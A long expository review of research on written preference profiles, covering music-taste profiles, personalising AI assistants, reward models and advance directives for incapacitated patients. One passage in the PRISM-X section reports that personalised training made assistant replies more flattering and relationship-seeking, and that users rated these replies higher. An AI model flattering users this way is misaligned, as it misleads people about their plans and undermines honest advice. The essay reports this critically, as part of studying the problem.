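Researchers can ask a person whether a readable profile of them is right. Ramos and colleagues instead had five students judge profiles of strangers, and the students found 87 to 90 percent of the profiles relevant.

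In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) asked 64 employees of Deezer, a music streaming service, to rate how well written profiles matched their musical taste. Three language models wrote the profiles, each from the 15 tracks that best represented a person's listening over one month, three months, six months or a year. Each employee rated 12 profiles of themselves and 5 of other people, in random order. They generally rated their own profiles higher.

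Whether the tracks came from a month or a year of listening made little difference. The choice of model mattered more. One participant, whose 15 tracks included nu-disco, reggaeton and "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)", rated the Llama and DeepSeek profiles 4 out of 7 but gave a 7 to Gemini's, which mentioned that they seemed to use music to relax. On average, though, Llama's profiles got the highest ratings. They often named artists despite instructions not to, and some participants liked that.

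The researchers then used the same profiles to pick out tracks that each person had played from among 1,000 they hadn't. Profiles that people rated higher led to slightly better recommendations if Llama or Gemini had written them, but not if DeepSeek had. A longer period of listening improved recommendations for two of the three models but hardly affected recognition. People who listened to popular music got better recommendations but didn't find their profiles any more accurate.

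All the participants were volunteers who worked for a music company, so they may have been unusually exacting about genres. Still, it makes sense that the profiles people recognize themselves in would not always be the most accurate. Almost everyone would agree that they enjoy "a diverse mix of music", but that doesn't help a recommender choose a track. The name of an obscure subgenre may help a great deal, even if it means nothing to the person who listens to it.

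People probably find it even easier to recognise themselves in statements about values, including ones that reveal little about them. Irene would agree that she cares about her family and tries to be fair, but most of her colleagues would say the same of themselves. Showing people strangers' profiles alongside their own, as Sguerra and colleagues did, would reveal some of these generic statements. Asking Irene to approve her profile would still be useful, because she might notice a false statement that no test on her past choices could detect.

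### From tastes to values

The lesson about training applies most directly to values profiles. A reader trained only on things people chose may learn how favourable they are in general but little about what they would turn down. Similarly, a description of Irene as warm and helpful might raise a reader's estimate of how likely she is to agree to any request, whether to cover a shift or to lie about a van. Someone testing the profile should check that it changes which requests the reader predicts she will accept, not just how many.

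The advantage for new users probably carries over too, because most people facing a large decision, like new users, have no record of similar choices. Irene has answered 200 shift offers but has never decided about a feeding tube. Vectors would help little with that decision, even if they are better than text at recommending films. They depend on many people choosing among the same options, and no service has a record of thousands of feeding-tube decisions by people who also made hundreds of other recorded decisions.

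A profile that predicts consumption well may not capture a person's values as well. One of the Deezer participants complained that the profiles featured genres they didn't care about, because they had streamed one track or artist a lot. The profiles also left out Carioca funk and Afrobeat, which the participant loved but seldom played, mainly because they didn't know where to find good tracks. Such a profile could predict very well what this person would play next week and still be a poor guide to what they want from a music service.

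Sanner and colleagues mention a similar gap among podcast listeners, who subscribe to some programmes and listen to others. This gap may make a recommender miss a few songs someone would like, but it can reverse a conclusion about their values. Suppose Irene watches detective series until one in the morning and is tired at work, and would rather be asleep by eleven. Her viewing record doesn't show that preference, so a recommender using a vector fitted to the record would keep offering her the next episode.

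Radlinski and colleagues consider it an advantage of text that people can write down what they want in future, even when their past behaviour contradicts it. Irene could add "don't suggest anything after half past ten" to her profile. But if the service judges profiles by how well they predict what she watches, that sentence will count as a mistake every time she watches something later than that. A model trained to write profiles that predict her viewing, like the summarisers that are rewarded for each correct prediction, would learn to leave the sentence out.

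## Giving a profile to an AI assistant

A recommender picks from a list, but an assistant writes its own answer, which a profile can affect in many ways. If Irene asks whether to take the distant job, her profile might change the recommendation, the reasons for it, the tone, or only the length. It might also make no difference, or make the answer worse.

### Text in the prompt or changes to the model

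Developers can fit an assistant to a person by describing the person in the prompt or by training the model on the person's choices. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods in a study with real users. Most assistants on the market use a description in the prompt, which Irene could edit and take to another company's assistant.

Training changes the model's parameters, and a separate model for every user would be expensive. The researchers therefore trained one model for everyone and gave each person ten vectors of their own. The program puts these vectors before the prompt, as if they were its first ten words, although they need not correspond to any words. Each person's vectors are a mixture of ten sets that all users share, so only ten numbers, the weights in her mixture, distinguish Irene from everyone else.

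The training data are pairs of answers, one of which the person preferred. The method, direct preference optimisation, gives each answer a score that depends on how much more likely the model has become to write it:

score = 0.5 × ln(probability after training / probability before training)

The formula from Nam and colleagues' reward model turns the two scores into the probability that the person prefers one answer to the other. Training adjusts the weights and vectors to raise this probability for the answers people chose. If the model becomes twice as likely to write the answer Irene preferred and half as likely to write the other, the predicted probability that she prefers the first rises from 50 to 67 percent. Irene couldn't read her vectors or correct a mistake in them, just as she couldn't with a recommender's.

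### Four models, compared blind

In 2023, 1,500 people described in a few sentences how they wanted an AI to behave, then rated answers from 21 language models. About two years later, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of them, born in 52 countries. Each person had four rounds of conversation: one about anything they liked, one about something that reflected their values, one about a controversial subject, and one about their emotional wellbeing. In each round, they wrote one opening message and saw replies from four models side by side, without knowing which was which. They picked their favourite reply, talked with all four models for at least two minutes, then ranked and rated them.

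The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The pooled model was that model trained on the ratings from the original study, and the individual model also had each person's ten vectors. The prompted model was an ordinary Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt.

| Model | Favourite opening reply | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
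|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

(The prices were hypothetical.)

Most of the benefit came from training on everyone's ratings. Adding the individual's vectors raised ratings by only another 1.5 points, and neither trained model clearly ranked above the other in the final rankings. The researchers suggest that people largely agree about what makes a good answer. They also point out that a person's question gives some information about that person. If people who ask about prayer tend to like a certain kind of answer, a model trained on their ratings can give that kind of answer to the next person who asks, without any other information about them.

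### Why the profiles did badly

Much of the disadvantage behind the 17.7 percent came from the prompted model's shorter replies, so the figure doesn't show that describing a person to an assistant is worse than useless. The prompted model's opening replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained ones. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that people would choose a reply by 1.57. At that rate, being 44 characters shorter than the generic model's replies would lower the prompted model's odds by about 18 percent, close to the actual difference of 20 percent. When the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted model was no longer clearly worse in people's choices or rankings. The individual model still had an advantage over the generic model, though it was smaller than before the adjustment.

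Some participants had asked for concise answers in their statements. The prompted model may sometimes have lost their votes by doing what they asked.

The 17.7 percent also combines results from two different prompts. For about half the participants, the prompt contained only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment. For the rest, it also contained the person's own statement and a profile that GPT-4o had written from their statement, conversations and ratings. The average rating was 52 with demographics alone and 59 with the fuller description. The generic model's average also works out at about 59, so the fuller description seems to have neither raised nor lowered ratings compared with using no description. But it did no better than demographics alone in the choice of opening replies.

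The models were also small by current standards, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, and the researchers had not tuned the prompts. Using the larger model didn't help, since people chose its opening replies less often than the smaller one's. Kirk and colleagues still expect prompting to work better with leading models, and today's are far more capable than either Llama model. The experiment is good evidence that adding a profile doesn't automatically improve an assistant, but we can't infer much from it about what a current assistant could do with one.

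People did not necessarily prefer the replies that best fitted their values, either. Grades from another language model indicated that training had made the replies more specific, but also more flattering and more geared towards forming a relationship with the user. People gave higher ratings to replies with any of these qualities, even after an adjustment for length. Irene might vote for an assistant because it praised her plan, even though she values honesty and would be annoyed to learn that it praises every plan.

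### Whether a true statement is any use

After the conversations, participants saw the statements they had written two years earlier, and 92 percent agreed that these still represented their preferences, even though the share who used language models daily had risen from 5 to 32 percent. When the researchers invited people to edit their statements, 47 percent did, changing 121 characters on average. The only theme that became clearly more common was a wish for personalised guidance.

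This is evidence that the statements stayed true, at least as descriptions of how people wanted an AI to behave. The researchers did not ask whether people's views on family, money or medical treatment had lasted as well. Agreeing with an old statement is also easier than writing the same one again without seeing it.

A statement can be true without being informative. "Be honest, accurate and unbiased" would probably get 92 percent agreement from people who had never written it, and it gives an assistant almost no reason to treat one user differently from another. Unlike Sguerra and colleagues in their work on music profiles, the researchers did not mix in strangers' statements, so we can't tell from the 92 percent figure how many of the statements were this general.

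Even an informative statement is useless if the model doesn't act on it. Suppose Irene wrote "Don't soften bad news to spare my feelings", and the assistant still wrote two cheerful paragraphs before giving her bad news about her pension. Her statement would be true and would distinguish her from many other users, so the fault would lie entirely with the assistant.

*PRISM-X* cannot show whether the profiles contained too little information or the models used it badly. The small gain from the individual vectors suggests that these choices reflected little individual preference, although ten numbers per person may have been too few to capture it. Nam and colleagues, however, trained their reader to use written summaries and improved predictions of real people's preferences by about three percentage points. Text profiles can evidently contain some useful information about what people want from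 a chatbot, but a reader may need training to use it.

### Simulated users built from the same profiles

Developers often test personalised assistants on simulated users, because these are cheaper than real ones. Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, their statement about AI, and their own description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's four real conversations, and in a harder version, it ranked them after holding its own conversations.

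The researchers measured agreement on each ranking with Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs. To calculate tau, take the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, subtract the number in opposite orders, and divide the result by six. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

| Ranking compared with the participant's own | Average tau | Favourite correct |
|---|---|---|
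| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

A tau of 0.22 means that GPT-4o put about 61 percent of pairs in the right order. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on about 79 percent of pairs. They gave both in the same round, so the 79 percent isn't a test-retest ceiling, and people might well have agreed with themselves less after two weeks.

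A more revealing baseline is to predict the overall order (individual, pooled, generic, prompted) for every person. This would have scored a tau of about 0.18, judging by how often each model beat each of the others. GPT-4o, with a profile and the full conversations, scored only slightly higher, though it identified the favourite more often than the roughly 31 percent expected from that baseline. Because GPT-4o had the profile in every version of the test, the results don't show how much of its success came from the profile and how much from recognising generally better answers.

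As in the survey studies, the simulation predicted the group's preferences much better than individual ones. The simulated users' overall preferences among the four models correlated with real users' at 0.98 or higher. That may be accurate enough for a company choosing which model to release, but not for one choosing a model to suit Irene.

Some of the errors clearly came from GPT-4o rather than the profiles. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model it saw as the best 45 percent of the time and the last only 7 percent of the time, although the order was random. People slightly favoured the last model, ranking it best 29 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the first. Changing the profiles would not correct this, but a tester could run each comparison in several orders and average the results.

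The users GPT-4o simulated also behaved differently from the real participants. They often repeated phrases from their profiles and agreed with the assistant far more. They tended to discuss remote work and universal basic income, while the real participants also brought up abortion and immigration. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the researchers note that more advanced simulators exist.

### Selecting the values that fit the question

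An assistant may use a profile better if it sees only the part that matters for the question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh built a method for this on the Schwartz questionnaire. A language model first rates how relevant each of the 19 values is to the user's question, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The method then multiplies each rating by the user's questionnaire score for that value. The score is negative if the user ranks the value below their own average.

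For Irene's question about the distant job, the calculation might look like this:

| Value | Irene's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for people close to her | +1.27 | 1 | +1.27 |
| Freedom to run her own life | +0.90 | 0.5 | +0.45 |
| Personal security | +0.60 | 1 | +0.60 |
| Tolerance | +0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Achievement | −0.80 | 1 | −0.80 |

The two highest products are for caring and security, so the assistant's prompt would include those two values, with short definitions and an instruction to give advice that fits them. Irene cares more about running her own life than about security, but the program leaves that value out because it is only partly relevant here. The prompt also lists up to two relevant values that the person cares little about, in this case achievement, with an instruction to play them down. If no value is relevant, as with a request to convert miles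 to kilometres, the program doesn't change the prompt.

With the small Llama model, this prompt scored 0.37 for matching people's value rankings, compared with 0.29 for the full list of 19 values. The difference was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at 0.35 to 0.21. Poole and Jahanbakhsh think the full list dilutes the information that matters. With the list, the model has to work out which values are relevant and how they compare while writing the advice, whereas the selection method does this beforehand.

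Part of the gain came from selecting values, and part came from the instruction to play some values down. The researchers chose the number two mainly because another method they were testing, which directly changes a model's internal activity, became unreliable with more than two values at once. The number has no special significance for written profiles.

The figures are also based on people's questionnaire scores rather than their choices, and the people profiled never saw the advice. In a separate check, human readers rated the selected values as only slightly more prominent in the personalised answers than in the generic ones (4.62 against 4.44 on a scale from 1 to 6). The improvement in rank correlation may therefore be much harder to notice in practice than the figures suggest.

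The advice also fitted people who put concern for others first relatively well, while people who put power, status or achievement first got the worst match under every method. The researchers suspect this is because the models' default tone is caring and cautious. If so, an assistant could serve Irene better than it serves an ambitious colleague with an equally accurate profile, because her values are closer to the ones it expresses anyway.

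Selection can also lose information in the profile. The relevance ratings are the same for everyone, but people can see different values at stake in the same situation. Most people judge an offer to swap shifts by its convenience, but Irene may also consider whether she would owe someone a favour. If the program rates independence as irrelevant to shift swaps, the assistant won't receive the part of her profile that explains her answer.

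### Profiles in reward models

If a reward model misinterprets a profile, any assistant trained with that model can learn the same mistakes. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on 2,830 questions, each from a different person. Every question came with criteria that a good answer for that person should meet. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the criteria and another that avoided them, and the reward model had to score the first answer higher. Human judges found both kinds of answer to be of good general quality, though they rated the ones that met the criteria somewhat higher.

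With no information about the person, most reward models chose correctly 60 to 75 percent of the time, and the best result in any subject area was 76 percent. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time, but what suits one person often suits most people. For example, one criterion for answering a question about a problem at work was advice on communicating with a supervisor, which almost anyone in that position could use.

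The researchers then added ten of the person's past posts to the prompt, and accuracy fell. Most reward models learn from questions and answers alone, so they are not trained to infer what someone wants now from their old posts. A reward model given Irene's posts about brass bands might favour an answer just because it mentions music.

Ma and colleagues next trained a separate model to turn the posts into likely criteria for the current question. When the reward models were given these criteria instead of the posts, their accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level with no personal information. The posts therefore contained useful information, but the reward models could use it only after another model had turned it into criteria.

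Gemini 3 Flash chose the correct answer 98 to 99 percent of the time when its prompt included the true criteria. A capable model can apply a person's requirements almost perfectly once someone has spelled them out. But the test was easy because the same criteria had guided the writing of the answers, and nobody asked the people who posed the questions which answer they preferred.

Short written profiles had mixed effects on the accuracy of personalised reward models. The researchers trained five kinds of these models, with and without profile text, and tested them in three subject areas. Adding the text raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons for a model with 8 billion parameters but lowered it in 10 of 15 for one with 3 billion. The highest accuracy was 71 percent, which the smaller model reached without a profile.

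### Profiles drawn from social media posts

Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, found a case in which profiles helped. They had a language model write short biographies of 826 users of the social network Bluesky, based on up to 100 posts each. They used the biographies to guess which books, films or news stories each user would like, and trained smaller models on these guesses. They then tested whether these models could predict real people's tastes from what those people had liked before.

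Training a small model, Gemma 3 4B, with real people's profiles raised its score for predicting tastes in books from 0.31 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Training it with invented people's profiles raised the score only to 0.51. All five models tested did better on books with the real profiles than with the invented ones. However, the real profiles did not describe the people whose tastes the models predicted. They helped by providing realistic examples of how interests go together, so the results don't show that a person's own profile would help an assistant serve that person.

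The researchers also checked whether summarising the posts into biographies had lost useful information. On film preferences, two models scored 0.44 and 0.46 when trained with the biographies and 0.43 each when trained with the raw posts, so summarising had lost nothing that mattered for this test. But Nemotron-Personas, a stronger collection of invented people, did nearly as well, at 0.43 and 0.45. Variety among the profiles may have mattered almost as much as whether they described real people.

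The same biographies failed on music, where training made all five models worse. Nearly a third of the biographies contained nothing related to music, so the models had little basis for guessing those people's tastes. The training examples were also half likes and half dislikes, while people in the test liked only one item in ten, and the trained models predicted far too many likes. Adding information about music to the biographies would not have corrected this bias.

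Li and colleagues had no more success predicting which chatbot replies people preferred in the original 2023 data that *PRISM-X* builds on. Those data describe people by categories such as age, gender and birthplace, so the researchers converted each biography into the same categories before training. After that, 87 percent of the training examples had the same label whether the profile was real or invented. The biographies could no longer make much difference because the conversion had removed most of what distinguished the people in them.

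A model can also rely too much on a profile. After training with the biographies, some models brought a person's interests into answers to unrelated questions. One mentioned the user's fondness for *Barbie* and the Japanese animated series *Tamako Market* when answering a question about hazardous incidents. The biography may have been accurate, but what a person likes to watch doesn't change the instructions they need for a chemical spill.

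## Advance directives: profiles read when the writer cannot be asked

If an assistant gives Irene bad advice about a job, she can ignore it and correct her profile, but she could do neither after a stroke that left her unable to communicate. In most American states, an advance directive takes effect only once the patient can no longer make decisions, so its readers cannot ask the writer what a sentence meant. Since the 1990s, medical researchers have tested how well relatives, doctors and, more recently, computer models predict what patients would want without being able to ask them.

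### Checklists, statements of values and named surrogates

Some directives are checklists of treatments. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* (Martins, Sousa and colleagues, 2022) used Portugal's official form, which lists three conditions: an incurable terminal disease, an illness with no expected recovery, and irreversible unconsciousness with failing organs. People choose which conditions to cover, then accept or reject 12 statements, such as ones refusing resuscitation, artificial feeding or blood transfusions. Doctors can follow these answers easily if the patient has one of the three conditions. Irene might not have any of them if she were awake after her stroke and had some chance of improving.

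Other directives state values in general terms and leave the reader to work out which treatments fit them. Suppose Irene writes, "I don't want machines to keep me alive." At 60 she gets pneumonia, and her doctors expect that she could go home after five days on a ventilator. Two years later she has the stroke, and they propose feeding her indefinitely through a tube from a bag of liquid food on a stand. If she meant that she didn't want to depend on treatment for the rest of her life, she would accept the ventilator and refuse the tube. If she meant that she didn't want to be attached to a machine, she would refuse the ventilator but might accept the tube, because she might not consider a bag on a stand a machine.

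A directive can also just name a surrogate. This covers every condition, including unforeseen ones, but gives the surrogate no information about what the patient would want. Many forms, including the Portuguese one, combine a checklist with a named surrogate.

### How often surrogates are right

American surrogates are generally supposed to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called substituted judgment. Since incapacitated patients can't say whether their surrogates chose correctly, researchers test people who can still answer. In one scenario, a person imagines having been in a coma for months after a stroke, on a breathing machine and unlikely to wake up. The person says whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer.

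Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise a 2006 review of 16 such studies in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* The review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers, and surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Bravo, Arcand and colleagues (2012) report in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* that the review found 79 percent accuracy for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58 percent for scenarios about dementia.

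These figures don't show how much the surrogates knew about the individual patient, so Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that ignores who the patient is. The rule predicts that people want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the researchers could apply it, the rule was right 78.5 percent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 percent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, because many involved familiar subjects such as comas. Still, knowing the patient gave surrogates no overall advantage over the rule, just as hundreds of survey answers gave digital twins no advantage over the item mean.

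The surrogates and the rule may have made different mistakes, though. Under the rule, doctors would feed Irene through a tube as long as she had a small chance of recovering her mind and some way of communicating. Anyone who had heard her talk about her mother's four years on a feeding tube would have good reason to doubt that she would want this. A surrogate who followed the rule except when they had specific evidence against it might do better than the rule or a surrogate alone.

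People often don't know when they lack such evidence. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 Swiss adults aged 50 or over about their partners' wishes for the end of life. More than 80 percent thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well. They also rated how important each of 11 things was to their partner, such as being free of pain or not dying alone. On average, they matched their partner's exact answer for 5.1 of the 11 and were right about whether the thing was important at all for 8.6.

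The same people also predicted their partners' answers to three questions about treatment and got an average of 1.9 right. Choosing the answer participants most often gave for themselves on each question would have got about 2.2 right. The comparison is slightly unfair because participants could say they didn't know what their partner wanted instead of guessing.

One reason for mistakes is that relatives assume the patient agrees with them. If Irene's brother would want every possible treatment for himself, he may well believe that she would too. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019), Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues asked 90 pairs of relatives to rank 47 statements about the end of life, first for themselves and then as they thought the other person would. On average, the predicted rankings correlated 0.68 with the predictor's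 own ranking but only 0.42 with the relative's real one. After the researchers adjusted for the predictor's own views, the second figure fell to 0.26. The participants had an average age of 35 and were mostly healthy, so many may never have discussed the subject.

### Whether documents and conversations help

The 2006 review found that surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand were no more accurate than those who had not. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were also no more accurate than next of kin. These comparisons are weak evidence, because families who talk about dying may differ from those who don't in other ways.

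A randomised trial published by Ditto and colleagues in 2001 avoids this problem. In it, 80 patients completed a directive with their surrogate present and explained their choices. Bravo and colleagues report that this didn't make the surrogates' predictions more accurate, and that the investigators called the result an "unequivocal demonstration" that such discussions don't work. Bravo and colleagues think this goes too far, because the discussion was a single short session with no teaching about directives, and patients had to write down their wishes whether or not they had thought about them before. But many families never have even one such session, so the trial is a reasonable test of what a form and a short talk can achieve.

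Martins and colleagues tried a longer discussion led by a doctor. They recruited patients at a Portuguese palliative care service and analysed results from 58 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients filled in the official form, and their surrogates filled in a copy as they thought the patient would. Half the pairs then spent 40 to 50 minutes going through the patient's answers with a doctor, while the others discussed the patient's symptoms. A month later, the surrogates filled in the form again. The table shows how often their answers matched the patient's.

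| Statement on the form | Discussed the form: before | After | Discussed symptoms: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resuscitation | 72% | 83% | 66% | 62% |
| No artificial feeding just to delay death | 59% | 76% | 62% | 66% |
| No blood transfusions | 76% | 83% | 59% | 41% |
| Effective pain relief | 100% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Average of all 12 statements | 70% | 77% | 72% | 69% |

Agreement rose on eight of the 12 statements after a discussion of the form and on three after a discussion of symptoms. With only 29 pairs in each group, none of the improvements was statistically significant. The 77 percent is also a weak result, because these surrogates had gone through the patient's answers only a month earlier and nearly everyone wants pain relief. Surrogates who answered wrongly may have forgotten what they heard or put down what they thought was right.

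Bravo and colleagues describe a trial with a much larger effect, in which Barrio-Cantalejo and colleagues assigned 171 pairs of patients and surrogates to three groups. Surrogates in the first group had no help, and those in the second could use the patient's completed directive. In the third, the patient and surrogate had two sessions with a trained nurse, who encouraged them to talk through different medical scenarios. The surrogates who had these sessions were right 84.5 percent of the time, while neither of the other groups did better than 58 percent. They may simply have remembered the patient's answers from the sessions, so the figure might have been lower a year later, or for a condition that nobody had mentioned.

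There is much less evidence that hearing about values helps. In a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft and Roberto, 30 surrogates heard an older woman discuss her values before predicting her decisions, and 30 others did not. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, report that the first group was more accurate. Bravo and colleagues emphasise that the groups did not differ statistically significantly on 27 of the 30 decisions. Both can be correct, but one or two significant differences would be likely by chance in 30 comparisons. So the study gives little reason to think values alone are enough, though it was too small to rule out a useful effect.

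In another trial, Pearlman and colleagues gave some American veterans a 52-page workbook and half an hour of counselling before a medical appointment. The veterans' healthcare providers became better at predicting the veterans' treatment preferences and values, but the veterans' surrogates did not. The providers could read the directives in the medical records and had prompts to discuss them, while the veterans had to decide for themselves whether to talk to their families.

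Readers may also misunderstand the illness rather than the patient. Clayton and colleagues describe a study of 14 pairs in which some surrogates watched a video of a person with advanced dementia and others only heard the condition described. All the surrogates who saw the video predicted the patient's choice correctly, compared with a third of the others. The sample is tiny, but it makes sense that two people would agree more easily about a condition they had both seen. A sentence in Irene's profile about her mother's feeding tube would mean most to a reader who had visited her mother.

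### From a stated value to a treatment

A reader who knows that a patient puts quality of life before length of life still has to decide what that means for the treatment on offer. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how language models handle this step. He gave four models two cases based on real medical notes, one involving chemotherapy and the other chest discomfort. In most versions of the cases, he added one sentence about what the patient valued. Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5.

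The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but on average the sentence changed the rating by only 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. Basu also describes this as 3 to 7 percent of the largest possible change, but on a scale with a four-point range it is about 13 to 27 percent. The change was in the expected direction in 63 to 100 percent of the cases that Basu could check.

When the models had no information about the patient's values, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet's and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 2. Switching models could therefore matter more than adding a typical sentence about the patient. Statements about accepting risk and about quality of life had the largest effects, and statements about autonomy had the smallest. Irene's profile says that she wants to run her own life but doesn't mention risk or quality of life,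 so it would probably have little effect on the recommendations.

A small change may be correct, since two patients with opposite values may need the same test for chest pain. Basu had no independent doctors to judge how much each recommendation should have changed. He also ran each version only once, and the models rated their own recommendations. Current models are more capable, and the results don't establish how well they would do. Still, the results show that a model's statement that it considered someone's values is poor evidence that those values made much difference. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering didn't help, and its recommendations changed slightly less than they did without the list.

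Patients can make their directives easier to interpret by being specific. *SpezPat*, a pilot trial with lung cancer patients, compared doctors who read a directive designed for that disease with doctors who read a general one. In most scenarios, the doctors with the specialised directive chose more of the treatments the patients wanted, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. This suits people who already know what they are likely to die of. Irene was healthy when she wrote her profile and would have had to choose which of hundreds of possible illnesses to write about.

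### The case against living wills

Fagerlin and Schneider argued in 2004 that policymakers should stop promoting living wills, because too many things have to go right for one to work. Later evidence supports much of their argument. In some countries, few people have a directive. Only 29,347 people in Portugal, about three in every thousand, had registered one by early 2020. Even when people write one, it may not reach the doctor. Four months after receiving Pearlman and colleagues' workbook and counselling, 48 percent of veterans had a directive in their medical records, compared with 23 percent of those given only a standard booklet. The surrogates in Barrio-Cantalejo's trial had the patient's directive in front of them and still did little better than chance.

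Fagerlin and Schneider thought that patients who want some control over future decisions should name a surrogate instead. A surrogate can ask the doctors questions and respond to circumstances that no document foresaw. But surrogates are wrong about what the patient wanted about a third of the time, so naming one is not a more accurate way to find out. The better argument for a surrogate is that someone the patient trusts will make the decision, which many people may care about at least as much as accuracy.

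Defenders of directives accept some of the criticism. *Hope for the Future* concedes that the standard legal forms have not given patients as much control as people once hoped, but argues that the original goal is worth keeping. KFF Health News reports a related complaint that hospitals turned directives into a "check-box" exercise without serious discussion of the patient's future. If that is the main problem, it would be more sensible to improve the conversations than to abandon the documents.

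Directives also have purposes that accuracy scores don't measure. Bravo and colleagues mention easing the burden on relatives and reducing their anxiety and depression after a death. They cite a study in which more than 70 percent of relatives of people with advanced dementia didn't know what care the person would want. Among those who had never discussed it, nearly two thirds wished they had. A letter from Irene might spare her brother years of wondering whether he made the right decision, even if he would have made the same one without it.

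A directive is probably most useful to people whose wishes are unusual. In one survey, three quarters of Americans said they wouldn't want doctors to keep them alive in a permanent coma. A patient who agrees with them gains little by writing that down, because most readers would assume it. But someone who wants treatment to continue could change the decision with a single sentence. An average over all patients may therefore show little benefit from directives even if they make a great difference to a few people.

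### Changes of mind and leeway for surrogates

A directive can be clear and still be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review by Auriemma and colleagues, who found that most patients' preferences about end-of-life care are stable over time and through changes in health. About 30 percent of patients, however, change theirs in ways that are hard to predict. Because this figure counts patients rather than individual answers, it doesn't mean that the best possible surrogate would be right 70 percent of the time.

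People who develop a serious condition are often more willing to accept invasive treatment than they expected, although some come to prefer comfort to a longer life. Healthy people may be bad at imagining illness, or they may form a view only when the decision becomes real. In either case, a reader can't tell whether Irene would have changed her mind. If she can still squeeze a hand or push away a spoon, those responses deserve attention too, because they may be the only recent evidence of what she wants.

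A person can allow for this by saying how closely the surrogate should follow the document. Surveys suggest that most patients care more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their family stress, but some would rather let the family decide. Relatives often don't know which the patient prefers. In the study by Hammami and colleagues, people chose one of five levels of family involvement in a decision about surgery, and their relatives predicted their choice only 47 percent of the time.

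It would therefore be better to ask. Irene told an interviewer that she wouldn't want a week on a feeding tube. If the interviewer had asked what her brother should do if the doctors expected her to eat again within a month, she might have explained that she was thinking of a permanent tube like her mother's. Her profile could then read, "My brother may agree to a feeding tube for a month if I'm likely to eat again, but not to a permanent one." This gives him a decision to make and a limit, which may be easier for him to accept than an order to let her die.

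### Predicting a patient's preferences with software

If a simple rule is as accurate as a surrogate, a better statistical model might be more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed a model based on what similar people say they want, and Annette Rid and David Wendler later developed this into a formal proposal for a patient preference predictor. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Rid and Wendler wanted to survey large numbers of people about their backgrounds, their values and the treatments they would choose in various situations. The model would then estimate what a patient who could no longer communicate would most likely choose, mainly to help the surrogate decide.

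Some philosophers object that even accurate predictions of this kind would fail to respect the patient. Suppose the model recommended withdrawing Irene's feeding tube because 70 percent of women in their late fifties who left school at 16 would refuse one. The prediction might be correct, but her age and education would not be her reasons for refusing. On this view, a decision made for her should rest on considerations she would have taken into account.

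Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, to meet this objection. It would be a language model further trained on material by or about one patient, such as emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Patients could also choose between pairs of invented options while they were well, which might reveal trade-offs they would find hard to describe. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, and estimate how certain the patient was and how much they would want their family involved.

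Researchers have begun to test parts of the idea. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke et al., 2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether they would want resuscitation. The best model was right 70.6 percent of the time, about as often as surrogates in many studies. But 63 percent of the 667 people whom Meier and colleagues selected from the same survey wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar in the full group, using information about individuals improved accuracy by only about seven percentage points over always predicting "yes".

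Other tests use language models. In Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost. It was right 70.5 percent of the time after seeing 28 of a patient's earlier choices. In a separate experiment, its accuracy rose from 53 percent with five earlier choices to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. In a second study, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted choices between donor kidneys. It was right 75.5 percent of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80 percent after five.

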